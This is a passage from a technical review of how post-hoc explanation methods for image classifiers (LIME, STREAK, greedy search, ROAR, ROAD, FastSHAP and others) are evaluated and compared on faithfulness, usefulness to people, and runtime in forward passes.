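3. Train a new network on the covered training images.
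4. Measure its accuracy on the covered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method.

ROAR retrains the network on images with pixels removed, so a fall in accuracy should reflect missing evidence rather than unfamiliarity with the holes. However, each combination of method and share of pixels removed needs its own training run. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) says ROAR takes too much computation to use at scale.

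ROAR also tests a new network instead of the original. Suppose every daisy picture has one flower in region A and another in region B, and the explanations name A. Once A is covered in every picture, the new network learns from B. Its accuracy stays high and the explanations look poor, even if the original network relied on A. And because ROAR gives one accuracy for a whole collection, it can't show whether the explanation of a particular photograph is right.

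The outline of the hole can also leak information about the class. If an explanation covers a bird exactly, the network can learn to recognise bird-shaped holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that such leaks strongly affect the results of removal tests. The leaks can even lower a good explanation's score, because an exact outline reveals more than a rough one.

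Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), requires no retraining. It fills each missing pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the network can't easily detect which pixels were removed. Rong and colleagues report that this makes evaluation strategies agree more often and reduces computation by up to 99%. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that jointly affect the prediction, uses ROAD for these reasons.

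A table in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) supports the claim about consistency. It gives ROAD scores for nine explanation methods on satellite images of burn scars, once with the most relevant features removed first and once with the least relevant removed first. The methods rank in the same order both times, although several adjacent methods differ by less than the reported variability. The paper notes that ROAD reduces some artefacts of removal but not all effects of unfamiliar images.

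*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows a remaining problem with ROAD. It smooths finished heat maps, or replaces each value with a local maximum, without using the network again, so the changes can't add any information about the network. Yet the smoothed maps got better ROAD scores in most comparisons, so ROAD still responds to the shape of the removed area. Explanations made of regions are blocky from the start, and their shape may be part of the reason they score better or worse than pixel maps on ROAD. The interpolation probably also works less well on a whole region, since filling thousands of missing pixels from the edge leaves a smooth patch that is easy to spot.

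### Overlap with the labelled object

Other tests compare the explanation with an area that people have marked. In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its top-ranked pixel lies on the marked object. Localisation tests compare a box drawn around the highlighted area with the marked box, and usually require their intersection to be at least half of their union.

These tests need a baseline too. On ImageNet, Agarwal and Nguyen found that a box around the entire image fails to locate the object just under 40% of the time, because the objects tend to be large. LIME's boxes failed on 28.05% of the images, just under 12 percentage points better than that baseline. The sliding grey patch failed on 41.9%, slightly worse than the baseline.

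The main objection to overlap is that it measures agreement with people, so it penalises a correct explanation that highlights the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) argues that explanations on real photographs have no right answer to be compared with, because nobody knows beforehand which shortcuts a network has learned. Many ImageNet classes almost always appear with the same background, and a network may well use it. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed insertion and deletion partly because those scores need no human judgement.

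Overlap between the chosen regions and the object is useful when separate evidence shows that the classifier relies on the object. It is also useful when the user wants to know whether the classifier relies on the object, as when a doctor asks whether a network used the lesion. If the method has passed other tests, low overlap suggests that the network relied largely on other parts of the image.

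### Causes known in advance

When the correct explanation is unknown, the cleanest solution is to build a classifier whose evidence is known. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with product reviews instead of images, training decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review. They then counted how many of those words each explanation method recovered. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees because removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction, as with A and B in the redundant example. The test is easier than one on images, because words don't need a segmentation or a fill, and LIME had 15,000 samples per explanation instead of the usual 1,000.

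*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pastes circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trains a network to tell the six shapes apart. The background carries no information about the class, so the evidence must lie on the shape. But the network may need only a corner to recognise a triangle, and an explanation that highlights just that corner would then lose points even though it is correct.

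Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built a flaw into more realistic classifiers by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To check the result, they added the same signal to other images. They classed a network as flawed if this switched more than 85% of those images to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

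The table shows how closely the heat maps of images with the tag resemble a map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means they are identical. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive signals, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Hands, flawed network | Hands, sound network | Dogs, flawed network | Dogs, sound network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
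| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when the network relies on it. But on dogs they mark it almost as clearly when the network ignores it, and the plain gradient does so even more clearly. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Testing only flawed networks would not have revealed this problem. The background blur was even harder to detect, and none of the four methods reliably revealed it.

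All four methods use gradients, so the false alarms may not occur with LIME or direct search. If a network doesn't use a tag, covering the tag should barely change the probability, unless the fill itself affects it. This is easy to test with the same networks.

### Stability

Stability tests compare the explanations from repeated runs or from slightly noisy copies of the image. They can expose a bad explanation but can't confirm a good one, because a program that always highlights the centre of the image would also pass.

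Many papers also scramble some of the network's learned parameters and explain the same image again, which should change the explanation. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that an influential study of this kind found that the maps from many gradient methods hardly changed, so they depended more on the photograph than on the network.

It is less clear whether an explanation should stay the same when someone retrains the network. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained networks to predict human ratings of image authenticity and explained them with LIME, Grad-CAM and pixel masking. Within one architecture, the maps were mostly stable across random starting points, especially for images that people judged authentic. But their VGG models, an older architecture, predicted the ratings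 well mainly by tracking image quality, so accurate predictions didn't show that a network used the same evidence as people. A difference between two networks' explanations may therefore reflect a real difference between the networks, in which case a test that counts it as instability would penalise a faithful method.

### Whether the tests agree

These tests measure different properties, so the choice of test matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proves that three common criteria can rank two explanations in opposite orders, even with only four features. Sufficiency measures the output when only the top k features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures the drop in output when those features are removed. The pairs {A, C} and {A, B} in the redundant example show how these two criteria conflict. The third criterion, infidelity, compares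 each feature's weight with the drop in output from removing that feature.

In the paper's example the drops are 12, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose the effects add up. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 put the features in the right order but have a mean squared error of 16. Weights of 12, 2, 3 and 1 have an error of 0.5, but their top two features together account for a drop of 14, one less than the best pair. The second list therefore does better on infidelity, while the first does better on tests of the top two features.

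These tests can provably disagree, and *DocXEval* (2026) measured how often they do for models that read scanned documents. It correlated how different metrics rank the same explanation methods. Five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly, and one more agreed moderately, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, showed no correlation with the rest. The agreement among the five is less reassuring because several of them are partly the same test, summarising how the output changes as features are removed.

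*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found a correlation of 0.452 between its held-out R² and an established metric called faithfulness correlation, within a single dataset and model. This suggests that both measure something real, but the correlation is too weak for one to replace the other. For images, the 2025 survey reports that ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion rank explanation methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that beat leading methods on existing metrics. A high score on those metrics therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that a heat map is faithful.

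### The husky and the wolf

Whether explanations help people is a different question, and the best-known experiment on it comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies with only 20 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of an Inception network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers built in this flaw deliberately to test whether people would notice it.

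The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct, without explanations. The two errors were a wolf without snow, labelled "husky", and a husky in snow, labelled "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or the background as something the classifier might use.

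| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students mentioned the snow only after seeing the explanations, a large change for such a small group. But no control group looked at the ten images again without explanations. Some students might have spotted the pattern on a second look, and being asked the same question twice suggests that something is wrong. Anyone who compared the images could also have found the pattern without explanations, since the presence of snow matched the predicted label in all ten, and 12 students had already mentioned it.

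The experiment also had no reliable classifier for comparison, so the drop in trust could mean that explanations help people recognise a bad classifier, or that they make people more suspicious of any classifier. The experiment does show that highlighted regions can help trained people notice a visible, localised flaw, but not how often they would find one that nobody had planted.

### Later studies with control groups

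In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants. People studied a classifier's predictions together with explanations, then predicted its answers on new images. One comparison group saw no explanations, and another saw uninformative heat maps, to control for the effect of seeing any highlighted picture. The three tasks involved a biased husky-and-wolf classifier, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier.

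Explanations helped with the huskies and the leaves but not with ImageNet. The husky result supports the LIME experiment, this time with proper controls, but the ImageNet result shows that the benefit doesn't extend to every task. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that extends the work, offers a reason. On ImageNet, the patches highlighted for the two classes looked much more alike than in the other tasks. If a network separates two kinds of animal by a subtle detail of the head, highlighting the head shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and a better choice of regions can't fix that.

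The study also found that methods with better deletion scores were not reliably more useful to people. The thesis found that insertion and μFidelity, another faithfulness metric, predicted usefulness no better. A better deletion score therefore doesn't show that people will understand the classifier better. This doesn't refute the scores, since an explanation can describe the network correctly and still not help anyone.

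Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and others in which highlighting regions with heat maps helped people no more than a simpler aid, showing them the most similar training images.

Many studies still ask people only for their opinion. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated on a five-point scale whether each heat map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. Such ratings measure satisfaction, but a satisfied user may still misunderstand the classifier. Detecting this requires a task with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output.

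Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder problem of finding an unknown flaw. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model. Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might rely on a misleading signal. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested concept activation, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and a method that shows the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

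| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for. The medians are slightly more favorable to heat maps than that conclusion. People shown SmoothGrad heat maps gave the flawed classifier a median rating one point lower than the sound one, with or without the warning, whereas people without explanations rated it no lower. But a median of 3 is noncommittal, which isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether to use the classifier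 in a hospital.

The images each group saw help explain the contrast with the wolf experiment. The students in the LIME experiment saw ten pictures that included both kinds of mistake, and the snow was plainly visible. An auditor who doesn't know about a hospital tag may happen to look only at X-rays without one, and explanations of those images can't highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to start with a specific suspected signal, then explain images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. Someone can also deliberately build a classifier so that explanations of this kind mislead the people who check it.

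Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that earlier measures of detection have serious weaknesses, and that explanations often contain information about a network's reliance on a misleading signal, but in a form that people often can't see. If they are right, a program that compares explanations across many images might find flaws that a person looking at a few highlighted photographs would miss.

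## Explanation quality against runtime

Running the classifier more often usually gives a better explanation, so a quality score means little without the runtime needed to reach it. Papers report runtime either as the number of forward passes or as seconds on one machine, and a method can look much faster by one measure than by the other.

### Where the time goes

The time for one explanation is roughly

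T = T_seg + Σ_r ⌈n_r / b⌉ · t_b + T_fit.

T_seg is the time to divide the image into regions, and T_fit is the time to fit a surrogate, which is zero for a direct search. The middle term covers the forward passes. A method works in rounds, and in round r it needs the classifier's output on n_r masked copies before it can choose the next ones. The hardware processes up to b copies per batch, and each batch takes t_b seconds. The brackets mean rounding up, because a partly filled batch still has to run.

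For Inception V3, the forward passes account for nearly all the arithmetic. One pass takes about 5 billion multiplications and additions. Fitting a ridge regression to 1,000 copies of a 30-region image takes about 1,000 · 30² = 900,000, less than a five-thousandth of one pass. Quickshift with LIME's settings compares each pixel with a window of 25 by 25 pixels, or about 56 million comparisons for the whole image, which is also small compared with one pass. But these steps often run on an ordinary processor while a graphics processor runs the network, so their share of the runtime can be much larger than their share of the arithmetic.

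The time per batch includes generating the fill. A flat colour takes almost no time, but an inpainter is itself a neural network. In the test by Lindl and colleagues, inpainting with LaMa nearly tripled LIME's running time.

### Forward passes for 30 regions and k = 5

The counts below are calculations from the algorithms, not measurements.

| Method | Forward passes | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
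| Greedy search on f(S) | 140 | 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 |
| Greedy search on the two-sided score | 280 | two passes per set |
| STREAK, ε = 0.75 | at most about 240 | 30 · (7 + 1) |
| STREAK, ε = 0.1 | at most about 2,070 | 30 · (68 + 1) |
| LIME, default | 1,000 | fixed by the user |
| Every set of five | 142,506 | 30 choose 5 |

STREAK builds one set for each of many thresholds, and ε controls their spacing. Elenberg and colleagues show that the number of thresholds is at most

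2 − ln(9k³) / ln(1 − ε).

For k = 5 this gives 7 thresholds at ε = 0.75 and 68 at ε = 0.1. Each arriving region needs at most one new pass per threshold, plus one pass for the region alone. The actual number of passes is lower, partly because a set needs no more passes once it is full.

The fast setting, ε = 0.75, makes the search crude because neighbouring thresholds differ by a factor of four. If the best single region has a value of 0.4, STREAK ends up with six sets, which accept a region only if it gains at least 0.2, 0.05, 0.0125, 0.003, 0.0008 or 0.0002. The last three accept almost any region that raises the probability, so they fill up with the first helpful regions to arrive, and only about three thresholds are selective.

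The number of regions, d, can change the order of the methods in the table. Greedy search for five regions takes 5d − 10 passes, which is fewer than LIME's default until d reaches about 200. LIME's default doesn't increase with d, but its weights become less reliable as d grows unless the user increases the number of passes.

The other is the number of classes. LIME explains five classes with the same 1,000 passes. Greedy search can share only its first round across classes, because that round tests each region alone. After that, the sets for different classes can differ, and five explanations take up to 30 + 5 · 110 = 580 passes. By the same reasoning, STREAK at ε = 0.75 could need up to 1,080, slightly more than LIME.

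### What batching does to the ranking

All of LIME's masked copies are known in advance, so the hardware can process them in batches of any size. Greedy search needs the result of each round before it can start the next, but within a round it can test all the remaining regions together. STREAK has to decide about one region before it can test the next.

With batches of up to 32 copies, the counts for 30 regions and k = 5 are as follows.

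| Method | Rounds | Batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy search on f(S) | 5 | 5 |
| STREAK, ε = 0.75 | 30 | 30 |
| STREAK, ε = 0.1 | 30 | up to 90 |
| LIME, default | 1 | 32 |

If every batch takes the same time, STREAK takes almost as long as LIME despite needing a quarter as many passes, and greedy search is about six times as fast as either. This is the worst case for STREAK, because its batches hold at most eight copies and a small batch often runs faster than a full one. Elenberg and colleagues point out that several threads could handle the thresholds in parallel, which would cut the time to about one pass per region, but STREAK would still have to process the regions one after another.

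The number of passes is the right guide to runtime on hardware that processes one image at a time. This situation was common in 2016 and 2017, and it still applies to someone who queries a remote classifier that accepts single images. If the user also pays per query, only the number of passes matters.

### From ten minutes to a few seconds

Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took about ten minutes. With 1,000 masked copies, each pass would take about 0.6 seconds. Explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took them under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples. The explanation method was the same, so the difference came from the classifier.

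Later papers give much shorter times for photographs. The last column shows each time divided by the approximate number of passes, assuming default settings where the paper's number is uncertain.

| Year | Method | Time per image | Rough time per pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | LIME on Inception (Ribeiro and colleagues) | about 10 minutes | 600 ms |
| 2020 | Beam search for sufficient sets (Shitole and colleagues) | 28 s | 14 ms |
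| 2024 | ReX (Chockler and colleagues) | about 6 s | 3 ms |
| 2026 | LIME with a flat fill (Lindl and colleagues) | 4.4 s | 4 ms |

LIME's runtime fell from ten minutes to 4.4 seconds, a factor of about 136, although its sampling method hardly changed. Faster hardware and larger batches probably explain most of the speedup. The networks and machines differ from row to row, so the table can't show which method is faster. The difference in runtime between ReX and LIME is smaller than the difference that switching between two generations of graphics processor would make.

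At 4.4 milliseconds per pass, testing every set of five regions takes about ten and a half minutes, roughly the time LIME needed for one explanation in 2016.

### STREAK on the flower classifier

The best-known claim about speed is that STREAK explains Inception V3's predictions about ten times faster than LIME does. Elenberg and colleagues tested it on their five-flower classifier, which they made by transfer learning, retraining the network while keeping most of what it had learned from ImageNet. SLIC divided each image into at most 30 regions, and each explanation could contain up to five of them.

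LIME was run with each of its three methods for choosing regions: highest weights, forward selection and Lasso. The running times are averages over 40 runs on eight example explanations. The chart's time axis reaches 2,500 seconds, which suggests LIME took about half an hour. This fits the paper's remark that one evaluation of a large network can take a few seconds.

STREAK is faster because, unlike LIME, it doesn't classify a large collection of masked copies before choosing regions. A second experiment in the paper confirms this. Elenberg and colleagues used LIME to generate and classify its usual copies, and STREAK only to pick the regions for the regression. This hybrid took about as long as ordinary LIME, so the speedup came from evaluating candidate sets directly, and almost none of it came from the streaming algorithm itself.

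Plain greedy search, which the experiment doesn't include, also evaluates candidate sets directly. It would take 140 passes instead of LIME's default of 1,000, making it about seven times faster, and would need no thresholds.

The factor of ten also depends on two settings that the paper doesn't state for this experiment: the number of copies LIME drew and the value of ε. If LIME drew 1,000 copies, STREAK must have used about 100 passes, which is plausible for a coarse ε with shared evaluations. At ε = 0.1, STREAK could have needed twice as many passes as LIME. LIME becomes ten times faster if the user asks for 100 copies instead of 1,000, but the random error in its weights then grows by a factor of about three, which might change the top five regions on a flower picture.

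The speedup is useful only if the explanations are as good, and the evidence on their quality consists of example pictures. Four of them show a rose, a sunflower and two daisies, all classified correctly. Elenberg and colleagues observe that STREAK picked out the flower while some of the LIME variants did not. In another example, the network's top prediction was "sunflower" and its second was "rose". The methods selected similar regions for "sunflower", but for "rose" the versions with STREAK found, in the paper's words, "the most rose-like parts of the image".

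This shows that STREAK can produce sensible explanations, but not that they are generally similar in quality to LIME's. The examples are few, and they are judged by what looks right to a person, while a classifier with only five flower types might well use leaves or background. The paper gives no insertion or deletion scores for these images. It also doesn't report f(S) for the chosen sets, although this would have taken only one extra pass per LIME explanation. STREAK would have had an advantage on that measure because it maximises f(S) and LIME doesn't, but reporting the values would have shown how large the advantage was.

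In the published reviews from NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, no reviewer asked for such a measurement. One repeated that the explanations were of similar quality and much faster to compute. Another asked how a user should choose ε, and called the reported tradeoff between speed and performance trivial because running more thresholds naturally takes longer and gives better results. That tradeoff comes from the paper's regression experiment, where a coarser ε cut the running time by more than a factor of ten with little loss. Elenberg and colleagues show no corresponding curve for images, so it remains unclear how to choose ε when explaining image predictions.

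### Greedy search and PhaseWin on ImageNet

In a much larger comparison published in 2026, Gu and colleagues tested PhaseWin, which saves passes by reusing previously computed gains, on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each of three networks. They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels and set SLIC to produce 50 regions per image. Each method had to rank all the regions rather than only find the best five.

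Two of the competitors use random masks. RISE, which averages the class probability over its masks, makes them by enlarging small random grids of ones and zeros. HSIC, the method from *Making Sense of Dependence*, takes its name from the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures whether two quantities are related in any way, linear or not. For patch j and n masked copies, a standard estimate is

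HSIC_j = trace(K_j H L H) / (n − 1)².

The entry of K_j for two copies is high if patch j is visible in both or hidden in both. The entry of L is high if the classifier's outputs on the two copies are close. The matrix H subtracts the averages. The score is therefore high when copies that agree about patch j tend to get similar outputs. Gu and colleagues turned the resulting pixel maps into region scores so that they could test all methods in the same way.

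| Method | Passes, ResNet-101 | Insertion, ResNet-101 | Deletion, ResNet-101 | Insertion, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion, CLIP RN101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.608 | 0.243 | 0.636 | 0.463 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.613 | 0.223 | 0.676 | 0.441 |
| Greedy search | 1,744 | 0.793 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.653 |
| PhaseWin | 908 | 0.767 | 0.156 | 0.799 | 0.598 |

On ResNet-101, greedy search used about 14% more passes than HSIC and raised the insertion score by 0.18. RISE used more than three times as many passes as HSIC and did no better, so the number of passes matters less here than how a method uses them.

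PhaseWin needed about half as many passes as greedy search and kept 97% of greedy search's insertion score on ResNet-101 and CLIP ViT-L/14. On CLIP RN101 it kept only 92%, but it still scored far higher than RISE and HSIC.

Greedy search should take 50 · 51 = 2,550 passes to rank 50 regions by the two-sided score, but it averaged 1,744, about what 41 regions would need. This is probably because SLIC often returns fewer regions than the user asks for. A reader who assumes that every image had 50 regions will underestimate how fast the number of passes grows with the number of regions.

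Gu and colleagues also combine explanation quality and the number of passes into one ratio, 10,000 times the insertion score divided by the number of passes. PhaseWin gets 8.45, greedy search 4.54, HSIC 3.99 and RISE 1.22. This ratio rewards using few passes far too much. A method with an insertion score of only 0.4 after 100 passes would get 40, nearly five times PhaseWin's result, even though its explanation would be worse than any in the table. Gu and colleagues warn that the ratio can mislead when scores are low. Separate columns for quality and passes are easier to interpret.

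### How much of the gap would remain in another test

The search methods have an advantage over RISE and HSIC in this comparison because only the search methods directly optimise the difference between insertion and deletion. The same results also include μ-fidelity, which none of these methods optimises. This measure removes random groups of regions and checks whether the drop in the output correlates with the total importance that the explanation gives to each group.

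On CLIP ViT-L/14, a plain gradient scored 0.188 on μ-fidelity, greedy search 0.174, PhaseWin 0.172, HSIC 0.160 and RISE 0.151. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while greedy search takes more than 1,700 passes. But on insertion, the gradient scored only 0.440, compared with 0.824 for greedy search. On CLIP RN101, the gradient-based method IGOS++ scored highest on μ-fidelity, at 0.222, while greedy search scored 0.210 and the plain gradient 0.208.

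μ-fidelity may be unfair to greedy search, because it needs a number for each region and greedy search only puts the regions in order. All the correlations are also low. But if greedy search described the network much better than the other methods, its lead here would probably be clearer. It still beats RISE and HSIC on both networks, so its advantage over random masks does not come only from the insertion and deletion tests, though that advantage is much smaller than those tests suggest.

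A user with access to the network's internals can instead use Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method made for CLIP's vision transformers. On CLIP ViT-L/14, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.649 on insertion and 0.279 on deletion, while RISE scored 0.636 and 0.316 with 5,000 random masks. A method that uses the internals can thus match RISE with a tiny fraction of the computation.

### LIME's missing row

Gu and colleagues didn't test LIME, so their comparison doesn't show how PhaseWin would do against it. Chockler and colleagues tested LIME but not greedy search or PhaseWin, and found that LIME did better than RISE on all three networks.

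Taking the two comparisons together, a reasonable guess is that LIME falls somewhere between RISE and greedy search, since LIME and RISE are so similar. But the two studies used different networks, regions and measures. Testing the guess would require running LIME on the same 5,000 images, which at 1,000 passes each would have taken about as much computing as PhaseWin did.

### The cost of five regions

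All the ImageNet pass counts for PhaseWin and greedy search are for complete rankings. A user who wants only five regions can stop much earlier. With 41 regions and the two-sided score, greedy search finds the first five in 2 · (41 + 40 + 39 + 38 + 37) = 390 passes, less than half the number PhaseWin needs to rank all 41.

PhaseWin can stop early too. In the best case it scans all 41 regions once and then rechecks four of them, which takes 90 passes. In the worst case it has to scan again after every region and saves no passes. So PhaseWin may still need several times fewer passes for a short explanation, but the published average doesn't show how many it saves.

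Batching also narrows the gap. In batches of 32, greedy search needs 75 batches to rank all 41 regions. PhaseWin accepts regions one at a time, so it needs at least 41 batches, and more whenever it rechecks a region and then postpones it. With its simplest policy, which rechecks one region at a time, most of these batches contain only two images. Halving the number of passes therefore may not halve the runtime, and on a large graphics processor PhaseWin could even be slower than greedy search.

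TRACE, which searches for a whole set of k regions, makes better use of batches. If it draws M sets in each of R rounds and scores them by f(S) alone, it needs at most R · M passes, and it can process the sets in each round together. Gu and colleagues, in the paper that introduced TRACE, point out that this budget doesn't grow with the number of regions. But the number of possible sets does, so a fixed budget covers a smaller share of them.

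CoPAIR, from the same paper, limits its computation by making the number of coarse groups proportional to the square root of the number of regions. If 64 regions form eight groups, testing every group and every pair of groups takes 8 + 28 = 36 evaluations, whereas the 64 regions form 2,016 pairs. When Gu and colleagues use either method to start a longer search, they include these first passes in the reported computation, which would otherwise be understated.

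### Explainers that answer in one pass

Another way to save time is to train a second neural network to produce the explanation. After training, it takes an image and returns a weight for every region in a single run, without querying the classifier.

FastSHAP, which Neil Jethani and others introduced in 2021, trains such a network to output Shapley values. The obvious approach would be to compute the Shapley values of many training images first and use them as targets, but this would be very expensive. FastSHAP avoids it as follows:

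1. Take a training image and a class, and let the explainer propose a weight φ_j for each region.
2. Draw a random set S of regions, in the proportions that KernelSHAP uses.
3. Compute the classifier's probability for the masked copy that shows S.
4. Adjust the explainer's parameters to reduce the error (f(S) − f(∅) − Σ_{j in S} φ_j)².

FastSHAP trains one network to solve KernelSHAP's regression for all images, instead of solving it separately for each one. A correction makes the region weights add up to f(U) − f(∅), as Shapley values must. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the error is lowest when these weights are the exact Shapley values.

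Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to vision transformers in 2022, using the transformer's own patches as regions. They also trained the classifier to handle missing patches, which reduces the problem of unfamiliar fills. Covert and others showed in 2024 that an explainer can learn from noisy, quickly computed estimates of the values, as long as the estimates are not consistently too high or too low. The errors then largely average out over the training images.

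In 2017, Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal trained a network to produce a mask directly. The mask should select a small region that is enough for the classifier to predict the class, and whose removal stops it from doing so. This objective is close to the two-sided score, but it penalizes the mask's size instead of setting a fixed budget. Training requires the classifier's gradients, so someone who can only query the classifier can't train the network this way.

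Training an explainer can take a lot of computation. If training uses 10,000 images 100 times each, with 32 masked copies each time, it requires 32 million forward passes of the classifier, plus the work of updating the explainer. These numbers are invented but realistic. The same number of passes would be enough for 32,000 LIME explanations at the default setting, or about 229,000 greedy searches with 30 regions and k = 5. LIME or a direct search is therefore the better choice for an auditor with 50 suspicious photographs. A service that explains millions of predictions may well save time by training an explainer, but it has to repeat the training when the classifier is updated.

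One-pass explainers also have limits that more training doesn't remove. Their networks have a fixed number of outputs, so they usually divide every image into the same grid, and the regions can't follow the objects in each photograph. FastSHAP is trained to predict Shapley values, so even an explainer that predicted them perfectly would rank A and B first in the redundant example. And because the explainer only predicts the explanation, it may be wrong on an image unlike its training images, without any sign of the error.

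Testing the chosen regions on the classifier takes two forward passes and would catch many of these errors. A user could also run greedy search on only the explainer's top ten regions. Choosing five of ten takes 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 passes instead of 140, but a region outside the top ten can never enter the set.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing two methods requires using the same regions and the same fill for both. Otherwise, a better segmentation or a more natural fill can be mistaken for a better search. SLIC tends to return fewer regions than requested, which also affects the comparison because the runtime of greedy search depends on the actual number.

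The methods should also be compared at equal numbers of passes, preferably at several levels. Published comparisons mostly test each method at a single setting, such as 5,000 passes for RISE and 1,000 for LIME, and these settings are often defaults. Running every method with 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 passes would show which is best for a given number of passes. It would also show whether RISE needs 5,000 passes or would have scored about the same with 1,000. The count should include every pass used to produce the output the user wants, such as five regions for one class rather than a complete ranking.

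Runtime in seconds is still worth reporting, because the number of passes does not show the effect of rounds. Times are comparable only on the same hardware, with the same network and with a batch size that suits each method. Using one image per batch favours methods that work step by step, and using large batches favours LIME.

The final test should be the same for all methods and include at least one measure that none of them optimises. A useful baseline is random search, which draws sets of five regions at random and keeps the one with the highest f(S). With 140 draws from the 142,506 possible sets, the best one ranks about 1,000th on average, in the top 1%. If greedy search or STREAK doesn't clearly beat this baseline with the same number of passes, its more elaborate way of choosing regions isn't helping.

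For 30 regions and k = 5, one can compute the best set exactly. This takes about ten and a half minutes per image, or roughly 17 hours for a hundred images on a single machine. Elenberg and colleagues had to judge STREAK by its pictures in 2017, when each pass could take seconds. Someone repeating the flower experiment now could report how close STREAK, greedy search and LIME came to the highest f(S) possible with five regions for each image.
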